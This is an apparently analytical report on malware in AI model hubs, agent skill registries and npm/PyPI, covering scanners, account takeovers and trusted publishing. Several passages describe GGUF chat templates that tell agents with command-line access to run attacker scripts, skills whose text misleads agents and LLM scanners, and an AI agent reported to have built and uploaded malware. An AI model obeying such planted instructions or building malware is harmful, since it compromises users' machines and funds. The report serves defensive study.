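The first large measurement dates from 2024. Zhao, Hou and colleagues built a scanner called MalHug and ran it for over three months on a copy of Hugging Face at Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company. The scan covered 705,991 models and 176,386 datasets. MalHug extracts suspicious code from a file, checks whether that code could send sensitive data somewhere like an outside server, and compares the code with known attack patterns. Researchers then reviewed the results by hand.

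The MalHug study found 91 malicious models, or about one in 7,800, and 9 malicious dataset scripts. Of the models, 76 used pickle or a closely related format and 15 used Keras Lambda layers. Some gave an attacker remote control of the machine, and one repository held code that stole passwords from the Chrome browser. Manual review showed that some flagged code came from researchers' harmless experiments. Nobody had a reliable collection of known malicious models to test against, so it is unknown how many malicious models MalHug missed. Pickle-based formats made up just over 55% of the model files counted, so scanners had a very large number of files to check.

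In February 2025, ReversingLabs described two malicious models that exploited the disagreement over damaged files. According to the German technology site heise, scans by Protect AI and ClamAV reported no problem, and Hugging Face's pickle scanner apparently didn't recognise the file as a pickle. The model that heise described looked like a test of the technique. ReversingLabs reported both models on 20 January, and Hugging Face quickly removed them. Two models are too few to estimate how often scanners fail, but they show that several scanners can miss the same file.

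The attacks of November 2026 relied less on pickle. On 26 November, Düzgün, of the security project Malspark, scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that 226,310 of them had GGUF files. Five of those were malicious, about one in 45,000, and together they had 2,428 downloads.

Two of the five models carried a hidden Windows program that gives an attacker remote control. Their account uploaded them on 22 and 24 November, and on 26 November changed their chat templates so that they would begin their answers with a command for the user to run, which would start the hidden program. The other three models came from a different account and used a template that, when a trigger phrase appeared, instructed any agent with command-line access to download and run a script.

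Düzgün's title refers to more than 2,400 victims, but the post notes that Hugging Face counts downloads, not people. The number of infected machines may be far lower. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026) attributes 1,946 of the downloads to the two models with the hidden program. Copies downloaded before 26 November lacked the template that prompts the user to start the program, and even with the template, the user had to run the command. The count of five, however, is a minimum, because a scan can find only the hiding places it checks.

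All five repositories were still online on 27 November. Cornelißen (2026) confirmed in *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* that Hugging Face had disabled them by 29 November. But an identical copy of one file was still available that day from Ollama, another service for downloading models.

In JFrog's case from the same week, the attacker was an AI agent. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises JFrog's report. On 24 November, a new account published a program for stealing passwords and keys, disguised as a version of Meta's Llama model. It had custom loading code, two malicious pickle files and a hostile chat template. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the program ran on the machine that had uploaded it and published that machine's secrets. The leaked secrets showed that an agent called ARTEX, running on GPT-5.4, had done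 the work. JFrog has not identified the person directing it.

Five hours later, the same account published a second model, which drew no warning from Hugging Face. It had no weights, so there was no pickle file for the import scan to examine. The harmful code was in ordinary Python files that would run if the user turned on trust_remote_code. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim. The case is still worrying because attackers can now try variations against a scanner with very little effort. Within an afternoon, the agent had moved from a model with three kinds of attack to one that avoided the pickle scanner.

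### Better scanners or formats without code

A model hub can ban code from weights. Package registries don't have that option with packages, so they have kept scanning them despite false alarms and missed malware.

MalHug's data included about 362,600 pickle-based model files. A scanner that wrongly flagged 1% of them would have raised around 3,600 false alarms and found at most 76 malicious files, so at most about 2% of its alerts would have been correct. If the same weights had been in safetensors files, the hub would only have had to check that each file followed the format, which a program can do without judging whether code is malicious. PyPI already applies a rule of this kind when it rejects a class of malicious ZIP file at upload.

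Registry experience therefore supports restricting the format of weights, but only indirectly, because no package registry has been able to try a complete ban on code. The main drawback is compatibility, since older models exist only as pickle files and some popular new ones were first released that way. Protect AI noted that Mistral 7B was available on the Hub only as pickle for several months after its release. A hub could require safe formats for new uploads and convert old files on an isolated machine, since conversion involves opening them.

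GGUF needs a stricter rule. A hub could reject GGUF files with extra data after the weights, as the safetensors loader already does. Düzgün's free tool can also rebuild a GGUF file without the hidden data, leaving the weights unchanged. Templates are harder to screen because models need them and a harmful instruction can look like a normal one. But many GGUF uploads are conversions of somebody else's model, so a hub could compare the template with the original model's and show users any differences.

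Scanners would still have to check custom loading code, but the methods from package registries apply almost directly because the files are ordinary Python. The second model in JFrog's case contained no weights, so it would have passed any rule about them. A scanner built for PyPI packages could at least have examined its code, and Hugging Face could have held the repository for review before anyone loaded it.

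## Scanning agent skills

A skill registry can't ban instructions from skills the way a model hub can ban code from weights files, because people install skills for the instructions. In early February 2026, ClawHub's only condition for publishing was a GitHub account at least a week old. It has since started running several scanners on every skill. ClawHub publishes the scanners' results, so researchers can compare them, which nobody outside GitHub can do for npm.

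### ClawHavoc and its three totals

*ClawHavoc* (2026), by the security company Koi, reports an audit of all 2,857 skills that ClawHub listed at the start of February. Koi judged 341 of them malicious, and 335 of those appeared to come from a single campaign, which it named ClawHavoc.

The attackers imitated popular kinds of skill, such as cryptocurrency trackers and YouTube summarisers, and wrote a professional-looking description for each. In it, they claimed that the skill needed a helper program from another website. The helper was malware that stole passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets. The skills' own files mostly contained no malware, only the false claim and directions to the download. Attackers on npm usually have to get harmful code to run themselves, but these attackers could simply ask users to install it.

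Published totals for the campaign differ widely.

| Count | Who counted | Date in 2026 | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 341 | Koi | 1 February | Malicious skills among 2,857 listings |
| 1,184 | Antiy CERT | 5 February | Malicious packages in ClawHub's upload history |
| 824 | Koi | 16 February | Koi's total after the catalogue had passed 10,700 listings |

Koi's figure rose from 341 to 824 because of growth. Antiy CERT, the response team of a Chinese security company, had already reported 1,184 in *ClawHavoc* eleven days before Koi's 824, so growth can't explain its higher count. Antiy CERT's count is probably higher mainly because it searched ClawHub's historical repository, which included uploads that ClawHub had already removed, whereas Koi scanned the skills on offer. If Antiy CERT also counted several versions of one skill separately, that would widen the gap further.

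The totals therefore don't all measure how risky the catalogue was. Koi's first count implies that about 12% of listings were malicious. Most of the 1,184 skills were no longer on ClawHub on 5 February, so it would be a mistake to divide them by the 3,498 listed that day and get 34%. Antiy CERT found 60 still available, with 14,285 downloads between them.

The security company Snyk reported a much lower count. In *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem*, Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues (2026) scanned 3,984 skills and confirmed by hand that 76 were malicious, but did not have time to review everything their scanner had flagged. They also found 1,467 skills with some kind of security issue, many of them honest mistakes. Later work has cited Snyk for 1,467 "malicious payloads", so readers may want to check what such a figure counts before relying on it.

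Most of the campaign was repetitive. Two accounts uploaded 1,067 of the 1,184 packages Antiy CERT identified, and one account published 354 on 31 January. A registry could have stopped most of this without working out what any skill did, by limiting how much a new account can publish and comparing new uploads with one another. Package registries face the same kind of repetition, so their experience with it carries over easily.

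### ClawHub's checks from February to November

ClawHub first removed the skills by hand and let users report others. Later in February, it began sending every skill to VirusTotal, as OpenClaw described in its announcement.

When somebody publishes a skill, ClawHub packs the files into an archive in a fixed way, so that identical files give identical archives. It then computes the archive's hash, a short fingerprint of the contents, and looks it up in VirusTotal's database. If VirusTotal has already analysed the same archive, ClawHub gets the verdict immediately. Changing one letter in a file changes the hash, so the lookup finds only exact copies.

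If the lookup finds no analysis, ClawHub uploads the archive for a fresh scan. Besides the usual antivirus engines, VirusTotal runs Code Insight, in which Google's Gemini model reads the instructions and any scripts and summarises what the skill would do. ClawHub approves a skill that Code Insight rates benign. It leaves a suspicious skill available with a warning and blocks downloads of a malicious one. It rescans every active skill daily, which helps when antivirus companies learn about malware only after its release.

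OpenClaw warned that this was "not a silver bullet", because an instruction in plain language doesn't match any virus signature. ClawHub therefore added a language-model scanner of its own, at first an OpenAI Codex agent with a prompt to look for risks specific to agents. On 1 June, OpenClaw announced a fuller version called ClawScan, which it had built in collaboration with the chip company NVIDIA. The Codex agent now receives the results of three scanners:

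- ClawHub's static analysis, which matches patterns in code and text
- VirusTotal
- NVIDIA's SkillSpector, which combines fixed rules with a language model and looks for hidden instructions, excessive powers and behaviour that doesn't fit the description

ClawScan bases its verdict of clean, suspicious or malicious on these results, the skill's origin and the publisher's record. A SkillSpector finding alone can't block a skill. In February ClawHub scanned skills after publishing them, but from June it scanned them first, about two months before npm made the same change.

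ClawHub has kept replacing parts of the system. In September, OpenClaw's *Security Audits* page listed another scanner, A.I.G, from the Chinese company Tencent, and described VirusTotal as "telemetry" that couldn't replace ClawHub's own analysis. By late November, OpenClaw had dropped VirusTotal from the list. Visitors now see a status of Pass, Review, Warn or Malicious. Any study of ClawHub's scanners therefore describes the set in use on a particular date.

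Under one of its newer rules, ClawHub rejects any skill that contains a compiled Python file, because A.I.G can't read these files and Tencent hasn't fixed this yet. For this file type, the rule avoids the mistake that Hugging Face's pickle scanner made with damaged files. Honest publishers are barely affected, because they can upload the readable source instead.

### Five skills that stayed available

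Unit 42, the threat research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, studied ClawHub between February and May 2026, when VirusTotal and an earlier version of ClawScan were the main checks. It found five malicious skills that ClawHub hadn't blocked.

Two of them posed as assistants for financial traders and used the ClawHavoc method, falsely claiming that users had to install something, which led to password-stealing malware. The attackers had changed the servers and the malware but not the method. In mid-May, one skill had a Pass from ClawHub's audit and the other had no verdict. This is the most worrying of Unit 42's findings because Koi had described the same pattern more than three months earlier.

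The third skill contained a file so large that scanners tend to skip it. JFrog publicly described the skill in March, but in mid-May VirusTotal still rated it clean and anyone could download it. A size limit would have stopped it, for the same reason that rejecting compiled Python works.

The last two skills needed no malware. One was presented as an adviser on banks, brokers and cryptocurrency exchanges. It had the agent fetch a list of products from the publisher's server and always recommend them through links that earned the publisher a commission. The publisher could change the list at any time without editing the skill. The other had agents pool their users' cryptocurrency in the operator's wallet, so that the operator could buy a new token cheaply before anyone else and later sell at a profit. Antivirus engines have nothing to detect in either case, since each step is an ordinary web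 request or payment.

OpenClaw deleted all five skills and banned the accounts after Unit 42 reported them. Unit 42 doesn't say how many skills it examined, so we can't calculate a miss rate from these five. But they show that ClawHub's scanners were missing both old and new tricks.

### Scanners that flag different skills

*ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) compared the results of three scanners for 67,453 skills at the end of May and found very little overlap. At least one scanner flagged 35,600 of the skills, and 81.9% of these were flagged by only one. OpenClaw and NVIDIA had expected their scanners to flag mostly the same skills.

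The scanners disagree partly because they flag at very different rates. SkillSpector flagged 48.7% of all skills, VirusTotal 7.8% and static analysis 6.6%. Even if SkillSpector had flagged every skill that VirusTotal did, most of SkillSpector's flags would still have been unique to it. It flagged 63% of the skills VirusTotal flagged, only moderately more than the 48.7% expected if the two scanners' flags were unrelated.

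The scanners also examine different things. Of the 206 skills that ClawScan rated malicious, VirusTotal flagged 150 and SkillSpector only 14, probably because the evidence was mostly in bundled programs, while SkillSpector mainly reads the instructions and declared powers. Of the 25,504 skills that ClawScan rated suspicious, SkillSpector flagged 75.3% and VirusTotal only 12.7%. The comparison can't show which scanner was right, because ClawScan had the other scanners' results when it gave its verdicts, and nobody checked those verdicts by hand for the comparison.

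Xiong and Zhang compared the scanners with human judgement. They used ClawHub's results from 22 June for static analysis, VirusTotal and a language-model scanner. All three had given a usable result for 61,990 skills. At least one flagged 24,148 of these, but all three flagged only 446. The language-model scanner was the only one to flag 15,874 skills, about two-thirds of those with any flag.

A flag here means a scanner rated the skill suspicious or malicious, and nearly all of these ratings were "suspicious". The language-model scanner rated 22,862 skills suspicious and one malicious.

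For the human check, Xiong and Zhang needed to reproduce each skill's exact files, so they considered only skills whose current version matched an archive from March in every file. Only 276 qualified. They drew 180 of these, including 100 that no scanner had flagged. Two people with five and seven years of experience in software security labelled each skill without seeing the scanners' results, then discussed the cases where they disagreed.

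They flagged a skill if it raised a definite concern that deserved human review, for instance about privacy or money. Being able to do something sensitive wasn't enough. They flagged 69 of the 180 skills, and Xiong and Zhang then weighted the results to represent all 276. The sensitivity and precision below therefore concern all skills that deserve review, not just malicious ones.

| Scanner | Sensitivity | Precision | Share of other skills it correctly left alone |
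|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 61.06% | 67.40% | 81.28% |
| VirusTotal | 25.11% | 50.74% | 84.54% |
| Static analysis | 21.67% | 74.84% | 95.38% |

VirusTotal's sensitivity is low partly because it looks for malware, and many of these skills had other problems. The figures are also imprecise. For example, the 95% interval for static analysis's precision runs from about 57% to 92%.

Of the skills that no scanner had flagged, 24.16% deserved a flag by the reviewers' standard, or about 37 of the 154 such skills in the pool. That standard was "worth a look", and the pool consists of skills that hadn't changed since March, which may differ from the rest. The result therefore doesn't mean that a quarter of the apparently clean skills on ClawHub are malicious.

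The published rates also imply that about 107 of the 276 skills deserved review. If 37 of those had no flag from any scanner, the three scanners together had a sensitivity of roughly 65%, only slightly better than the 61% of the language-model scanner alone. Precision falls to about 57%, because the other two scanners add false alarms as well as correct flags. Adding them seems to have helped very little in finding skills that deserve review. They may still be worth running for malware, which is rare in a pool this small.

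### What it would cost to read every flag

If a reviewer needs ten minutes to read a flagged skill, including its scripts, and decide whether it fits its description, reviewing 24,148 skills would take about 4,000 hours, or roughly two years of full-time work for one person. The ten minutes is a guess. It is longer than the minute assumed earlier for a package alert because "suspicious" is vaguer than "contains malware".

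ClawHub could hire a few people and finish that in months, but keeping up afterwards would be harder. OpenClaw reported in June that ClawScan ran on thousands of newly published versions a day. If there were 2,000 a day and the scanners flagged the same share, 39%, reading the flags would take 130 hours a day, the work of about 16 people. A registry could reduce this work by showing reviewers only what had changed since the last version they approved.

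Reviewing only the 446 skills that all three scanners flagged would take about 74 hours, but it would be a poor way to save time because the scanners look for different problems. A skill can be plainly harmful in a way that only one of them is built to detect. In Koc and colleagues' data, all three scanners flagged at most 14 of the 206 skills that ClawScan rated malicious.

### When two reports describe one act

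Two scanners may flag the same skill for different reasons, or describe the same problem in different words. Gao and colleagues tried to separate these cases. They collected reports from four scanners (SkillSpector, Snyk, Socket and Agent Trust Hub) on 386 skills that both ClawHub and skills.sh listed. They translated each scanner's risk categories into a common set of mechanisms, meaning the ways a risk operates, such as running code or manipulating the agent's instructions.

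The reports contained 773 distinct pairs of a skill and a mechanism. Of these, 618 (79.9%) appeared in only one scanner's report. When Gao and colleagues ran three open-source scanners on 317 skills that a benchmark labels as malicious, the share was 82.4%. So the scanners' reports differ about as much on known malicious skills as on ordinary ones.

Some of the gap arises because scanners label the same problem differently. In one malicious skill, both Cisco's scanner and another called Caterpillar reported the same command, which downloads and runs a program. Cisco's scanner classified it as a supply-chain attack because the command installed a dependency without fixing its version, while Caterpillar described it as running remote code. Gao and colleagues count these as two mechanisms, each reported by a single scanner, although a reviewer would see one problem. The 79.9% figure therefore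 overstates how often one scanner finds something the others miss, though it is unclear by how much.

Gao and colleagues also measured how much each scanner contributed. Agent Trust Hub alone supplied 72.3% of the pairs for the marketplace skills, and adding SkillSpector brought the share to 91.5%. Socket supplied no pairs that the other scanners missed. Nobody checked whether the reported risks were real, and a scanner that raised every possible concern about every skill would supply 100% of the pairs, so a registry can't conclude from these shares that two scanners are nearly as good as four.

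This makes a row of badges hard for users to interpret. Three passes and one warning could mean that three scanners found the risk but rated it too minor for a warning, or that they never checked for it. Of the three scanners that passed the *voice-message* skill, two didn't report its exposed access token. A registry could help by showing, next to each result, what that scanner checks for.

### Looking only for malice

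A scanner that looks for skills "worth review" will produce a much longer list than one that looks only for malicious skills, because so many skills do something sensitive. In *MALSKILLS*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) scanned 150,108 skills from seven registries and flagged 620. They reviewed these by hand and confirmed 400 as malicious, but were still waiting for the registries to agree.

That is a precision of about 65%. The 220 false alarms amount to 0.15% of the skills scanned. Reading all 620 flags would take roughly 100 hours at ten minutes each, which several people could finish in a week. The work of reviewing flags ruled out malware scanning at PyPI in 2022, but it needn't rule it out for skills.

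Wang and colleagues designed their scanner, MalSkills, for attacks that span several files. In one example, the instructions direct the agent to collect material for a fault report, a settings file adds the user's cloud credentials, and a script sends everything to an outside server. Each file looks like ordinary technical support. MalSkills first lists the sensitive operations in every file, using fixed rules for code and a language model for prose. It then traces which data passes between operations, and finally looks for harmful combinations, such as credentials that end up in an outgoing message.

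On a benchmark of 200 skills, MalSkills had an F1 score of 93% and wrongly flagged 5% of the harmless ones. At that rate, it would have raised about 7,500 false alarms across the seven registries, but it raised 220. The harmless skills in the benchmark may have been unusually hard to judge. The F1 score also depended on the scanner's language model, and fell to 76% with the weakest one Wang and colleagues tried.

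The number of malicious skills that MalSkills missed in the seven registries is unknown. Snyk's test has a similar gap, because its confirmed malicious skills were ones that the scanner had already flagged. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues report that their most serious alerts caught 90–100% of these skills, but that tells us little about skills that the scanner overlooked. They also report that these alerts flagged none of the 100 most popular skills on skills.sh. This finding is more useful, as it suggests that alerts about malice needn't burden well-known publishers.

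### Why prose is harder to judge than code

Package scanners already struggle to tell a harmful use of a function from a legitimate one. This is harder with skills, because harmful and legitimate uses often differ only in purpose.

Koc and colleagues describe a skill that copies a user's notes from the meeting app Granola into local files, using the login token already on the user's computer. SkillSpector gave it a risk score of 100, compared with an average of 22 for clean skills, but ClawScan rated it clean because its description disclosed all of this and people installed it for that purpose. Koi found another skill that read secret keys from the user's computer, but its stated purpose was to report the weather, and it sent the keys to a stranger. Reading a user's credentials can therefore be either legitimate or malicious, depending on the skill.

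Labels such as "data exfiltration", the unauthorised removal of data, are therefore weak evidence. SkillSpector applied that label to 1,196 (2.9%) of the skills that ClawScan rated clean and 996 (3.9%) of those it rated suspicious. This difference is too small to be much help to a reviewer sorting skills. Legitimate skills may also need to send data out, as an email summariser does when it delivers its summaries. The label "dangerous code execution" was more informative, since SkillSpector applied it to 5.2% of suspicious skills and 0.7% of clean ones.

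ClawHub tries to address this by checking whether a skill is coherent, meaning that its name, description, requested powers and contents fit what a user would reasonably expect. This test is sensible and can catch problems in skills from trusted people. For example, a known OpenClaw maintainer published a Roku television controller, but ClawScan rated it suspicious because it could also take commands through the messaging service Telegram, with barely any mention of this.

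A coherent skill can still be harmful. A dishonest publisher can disclose a harmful feature in a long description that few users will read, and some skills work as described but harm other people. ClawScan rated one browser skill malicious because it openly offered to get around websites' defences against bots. Its users would get what the description promised, much as with an abliterated model, so a registry needs a rule about acceptable uses to justify removing it.

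Skills are written to influence language models, so a scanner that relies on one has a further weakness that a virus scanner lacks. Wang and colleagues point out that instructions or reassuring explanations in a skill can mislead the model judging it. ClawHub gets some protection from using several kinds of scanner, since such text doesn't stop a fixed rule from matching. But ClawScan, which makes the final decision, is also a language model.

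A skill's safety also depends on things the registry can't see. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found that 17.7% of ClawHub's skills fetch content from third parties, such as web pages or forum posts. Even if a skill is harmless, a page it fetches next month could contain an attacker's instructions. Whether those instructions do any harm depends on the agent host. If the host asks the user before sending each message, the user has a chance to stop a leak. If the host lets the agent read every file and send messages freely, the same skill could give away the user's passwords.

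## Stolen maintainer accounts and publishing credentials

The ClawHavoc attackers had to persuade people to install skills from unknown accounts. Someone who takes over a popular project doesn't have to do this, because its users already trust it, their machines may fetch new versions automatically, and other packages may depend on it. For example, flat-cache, one of the packages hijacked along with keyv in August 2026, supports ESLint, a common tool for checking JavaScript code. Raj (2026), in *NPM Malware Compromises keyv and cacheable with 500M+ Weekly Downloads*, points out that many projects install flat-cache only because another package needs it.

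A takeover also gets past several of the defences described so far, because limits on new accounts don't affect an old one and the publisher's good record helps the attacker. According to Security Boulevard's *Open Source Malware Instances Increased 73% in 2025*, the security company ReversingLabs sees attackers moving from little-used projects to popular ones, through which they can reach thousands of other applications.

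### Three ways to publish in someone else's name

Attackers can trick maintainers into revealing their logins. A phishing email imitates a message from the registry and links to a copy of its login page. PyPI dealt with a widespread attack of this kind in 2025. Attackers put more effort into valuable targets. On the blog Adventures in Nodeland, a maintainer describes a polite, professional contact who kept pressing them to install "review software" from a direct download link. The same campaign targeted people behind Lodash, dotenv and Express, which are among the most widely used JavaScript packages.

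Anyone who steals a maintainer's publishing token can publish without logging in. Maintainers keep these tokens on laptops and in build services.

Attackers may not need to steal anything if they can interfere with a project's build workflow, the list of steps that a service such as GitHub Actions follows to test, package and publish a new version. On 28 August 2026, an attacker published ten malicious versions of an npm package with about 671,000 monthly downloads. SafeDep's *Mini Shai-Hulud Strikes Again* explains that any GitHub user could trigger the project's release workflow, which ran that user's code with permission to publish.

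### Shai-Hulud and its successors

Shai-Hulud, the npm worm of 2025, used stolen credentials to spread by itself. Suppose the maintainer of the invoice library installs an infected package. Its install script searches her laptop for tokens, finds the one for npm, and publishes an infected version of her library under its usual name. Some of her users maintain packages too, and when they update, the worm does the same on their machines.

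GitHub describes two waves, the first of which started from hijacked maintainer accounts. The second targeted build machines more heavily, collected a wider range of secrets and could also destroy data. It raised each infected package's version number slightly so that the new version looked like a routine update.

The worms of 2026 depended less on stored tokens. When Mini Shai-Hulud, which appeared in May, infected a build machine that had permission to publish, it requested a fresh credential as the legitimate build would have. OpenSourceMalware traces the worm to a group called TeamPCP, which got in through TanStack, a family of JavaScript packages. The worm spread from npm to PyPI within hours. TeamPCP then released the worm's code publicly, and in June somebody used it in a campaign known as Miasma, which began with 32 packages from the software company Red Hat.

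| Campaign | Began | Known reach | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shai-Hulud, both waves | 2025 | More than 1,000 npm packages | Security Boulevard |
| Mini Shai-Hulud | May 2026 | About 170 packages on npm and PyPI | OpenSourceMalware |
| Miasma | 1 June 2026 | More than 80 packages and 286 versions | OpenSourceMalware |
| keyv and related packages | 4 August 2026 | At least 384 packages and 1,136 versions | Raj |

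The August figures date from the day of the attack, so the final count was probably higher. But the number of packages is a poor measure of harm, because the first 11 packages the attackers hit accounted for far more downloads than the other 370 or so combined.

Those two groups were also compromised in different ways. Somebody added malicious files to the source repository behind keyv, and the project's build workflow published them without using a stored token. The malware then reached other maintainers' packages mostly through stolen npm tokens, many of them probably taken from build machines that had installed an infected package. Removing tokens might therefore have protected most of the packages in this attack, but it would not have protected the ones that nearly everybody downloads.

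### Two-factor login and what it doesn't cover

Two-factor login requires a second proof of identity besides the password, often a six-digit code from an app. This stops an attacker who has only the password. But an attacker can use a fake login page to collect the code too and enter it on the real site before it expires. A security key or passkey resists this because it is tied to the real site's address and won't work on a copy. More than 52% of PyPI's active users had a security key or passkey by the end of 2025. PyPI also asks people who log in with codes to confirm by email that they are using a trusted device.

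Even the best key protects only the login, so if a maintainer installs an attacker's program, such as the fake review software, that program may be able to act through an already open session.

Account recovery is another weak point, because an attacker can pose as a locked-out maintainer. PyPI resolved 2,221 recovery requests in 2025. An attacker can also take over a maintainer's email address by buying its domain after it expires. InfoQ's *GitHub Hardens npm and Actions Defaults, Drawing Debate over Delays versus Signing* (2026) quotes a commenter who paid eight dollars for the expired domain in the email address of a package's only author. By resetting the author's password, the commenter could have sent code to about 70,000 companies. PyPI now checks periodically for expired domains.

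Since June 2026, npm has put high-impact accounts into read-only mode for 72 hours after a change of email address or the use of a recovery code. GitHub says the delay gives the real maintainer time to respond, and it probably helps when the maintainer is paying attention. The commenter who bought the domain pointed out that the delay wouldn't have made any difference in that case, and others objected that maintainers sometimes go away for longer than three days.

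Publishing tokens are a bigger gap, because a program that publishes unattended can't press a security key. GitHub has ended npm's long-lived "classic" tokens, and maintainers now have to replace tokens at least every 90 days, which has annoyed many of them, according to *NPM registry sets stage for more secure package publishing*. This limit does little to stop a worm that uses a token within minutes of stealing it, but it helps against attackers who save some stolen tokens for a new campaign weeks or months later, as GitHub says they do.

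### How trusted publishing replaces the token

Trusted publishing does away with the stored token. Trail of Bits' *Trusted publishing* (2023) describes its introduction on PyPI, and GitHub (2025) made it generally available on npm in July 2025. If the invoice library's maintainer uses it with GitHub's build service, a release works like this:

1. In the package's npm settings, she names the GitHub repository and the workflow file that may publish it. She does this once.
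2. When she starts a release, GitHub runs the workflow on a temporary machine and gives it a signed identity token, which states the repository and workflow it belongs to.
3. The workflow sends the identity token to npm. npm checks GitHub's signature, confirms that GitHub issued the token for use with npm, and compares the details with her settings.
4. If everything matches, npm issues a publishing credential that works for this one package and expires within minutes.
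5. The workflow publishes the new version and discards the credential.

Trusted publishing leaves no credential for a worm to find between releases, an advantage that Optimism, a blockchain project, stressed when it explained its switch. But npm supports it only on cloud-hosted build machines, and a package must already exist before its maintainer can set it up. Turning it on also doesn't disable old tokens, so a forgotten token still works until the maintainer changes a separate setting.

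More than 50,000 PyPI projects used trusted publishing by the end of 2025, and it accounted for over 20% of the year's file uploads. That is good progress for an optional feature, but up to 3.1 million files were still uploaded by other means that year.

Trusted publishing also makes a project's source repository as sensitive as its registry account. In the Red Hat attack, the attacker took over a maintainer's GitHub account and used it to add a counterfeit release workflow to temporary branches (side copies of the project), which avoided the protections on the main branch. Proulx (2026) explains in *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* that npm accepted the releases because it checked the workflow's filename and not the branch. Maintainers can reduce this risk by filling in an optional field in their npm settings that names a protected GitHub environment, so that releases must also meet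 that environment's conditions.

GitHub has also blocked the method used in SafeDep's case. Since October, npm has rejected identity tokens from workflows triggered by issue comments.

### Trusting a repository's name

A more basic flaw in npm's trusted publishing became public in October 2026. Researchers at Bloom Security found that npm identified a maintainer's repository by its name instead of the permanent number that GitHub assigns it and includes in the identity token. If a maintainer renamed or deleted the repository, somebody else could often claim the old name and publish to the package. Bloom counted more than 1,500 exposed packages (Zorz, 2026, *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover*).

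The flaw affected only packages whose configured repository had never published a version, according to The Hacker News' *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (2026). After a first successful release, npm relied on the permanent number. The exposed packages were mostly small, with a little over a million monthly downloads combined. Small packages may matter more than they used to, because agents install so many. Bloom estimates that agents install about 70 packages a month on a typical machine and nearly 350 on a developer's, not counting dependencies.

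Bloom reported the flaw on 6 June, and GitHub confirmed it three days later but didn't announce a fix until 2 October. A new configuration now expires after 48 hours unless it is used for a successful release, which ties it to the repository's permanent number. It isn't known whether anyone had exploited the flaw. PyPI had anticipated at least part of the problem, and its *Internals and Technical Details* mentions extra checks against people who re-create a deleted account under its old name.

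### What signed provenance proves

A provenance attestation is a signed record of where and how a build service made a package. npm adds one automatically when a public project uses trusted publishing from GitHub or GitLab. On PyPI, 17% of uploads in 2025 came with an attestation of some kind.

Provenance can expose a release that an attacker made on another machine with a stolen token. In the August attack, the versions published with stolen tokens generally had no provenance. An installer that required provenance for any package that previously had it could have blocked some of these versions, though many of the packages may never have had it.

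Provenance doesn't help when the attacker uses the project's real workflow. The first malicious versions of keyv had valid provenance, as did the infected TanStack and Red Hat packages. *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino, 2026) reports another malicious package with valid provenance in September.

The record can still contain a useful clue. Red Hat's provenance correctly named the temporary branch, but nobody checked it. An attacker exploiting the flaw that Bloom found would also have left a record naming the wrong repository. Few users will read these records, so it would make more sense for the registry to compare each one with the previous version's and hold back a release that came from an unfamiliar repository or branch. Honest maintainers sometimes move their projects, so the registry would need to let them confirm the change.

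### A person approves each release

Staged publishing adds a step that a build machine can't complete alone. The workflow uploads the package to a waiting area, and nobody can install the new version until a maintainer approves it with two-factor login. The Hacker News (2026) reported the feature's launch on npm in May 2026. Since September, the maintainer has also had to wait for the malware scan to finish, according to GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026).

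Requiring a maintainer to approve each release would have seriously hindered the worms of 2026. An infected build machine could still have prepared a malicious version, but most maintainers would have been suspicious of a release they hadn't started. The approval step can work even if the maintainer never reads the code, which matters because few will read every line of every release.

A patient attacker could instead slip malicious code into a genuine release, which the maintainer would approve because they were expecting a new version. npm lets maintainers download and inspect the staged files, but it also lets them approve up to 100 packages with a single two-factor check. Bulk approval is convenient for companies that release many packages together, but it encourages people to approve without looking. Staged publishing also can't stop an attacker who has full control of a maintainer's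 logged-in computer.

Its biggest limitation so far is that maintainers don't have to use it. InfoQ noted in August that adoption was uneven. npm has since changed the default for new trusted-publishing configurations so that they can only stage a release unless the maintainer also allows direct publishing. Configurations created before the launch in May kept their permission to publish directly.

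### Whether malware fell because of these controls

Security Boulevard reports that ReversingLabs counted 1,575 malicious packages on PyPI in 2024 and 891 in 2025, a fall of 43%. PyPI was improving its account security over the same period, which may have contributed to the fall, but these figures are only weak evidence that it did.

The main problem is that the count includes projects that attackers registered themselves, not only takeovers. Neither two-factor login nor trusted publishing stops people from uploading malware under their own accounts. A single attacker with an automated script can also add hundreds of packages to a year's total, so the fall may mean only that one or two busy campaigns ended.

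Attackers may also have moved from PyPI to other registries. In 2025, ReversingLabs' count of malicious packages across the registries it studied rose by 73% to more than 10,000, and npm accounted for 90% of the activity. If attackers did choose npm over PyPI, PyPI's controls might have contributed, or npm might just have been a more attractive target.

Counts also vary by source. PyPI's total of malware reports for 2025 was over twice ReversingLabs' figure, although several reports can concern one package. Comparing how often attackers took over projects with and without each control would be more informative. That would still need care, because popular projects are more tempting to attackers and perhaps more likely to have good security.

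The individual attacks are better evidence. The August malware reached most of its packages through stored tokens, so removing those tokens closes that route. Where attackers used a project's own workflow, an approval rule would have meant that a maintainer would have had to approve the release before it reached users.

### What Hugging Face and ClawHub ask of publishers

These controls should carry over to models and skills more easily than scanning, because they concern who is publishing and don't require anyone to understand the upload. Both Hugging Face and ClawHub have adopted some of them.

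Hugging Face offers its own form of trusted publishing, with credentials that expire after 60 minutes. Only someone with write permission for a repository can choose which workflows may use trusted publishing there. Hugging Face still offers ordinary access tokens, and new accounts can publish immediately, as the AI agent in JFrog's case did in November.

ClawHub has stronger rules for plugins, which are packages of code that extend OpenClaw itself, than for skills. The July 2026 version of OpenClaw's *Publishing* sets out these requirements:

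| | Skills | Plugins |
|---|---|---|
| Who can publish | Someone whose token is valid for the chosen owner | The same, and the package name must match the owner |
| Automated publishing | With a stored token | With a stored token, or trusted publishing after the first release |
| Before release | Automated security checks | Automated security checks |

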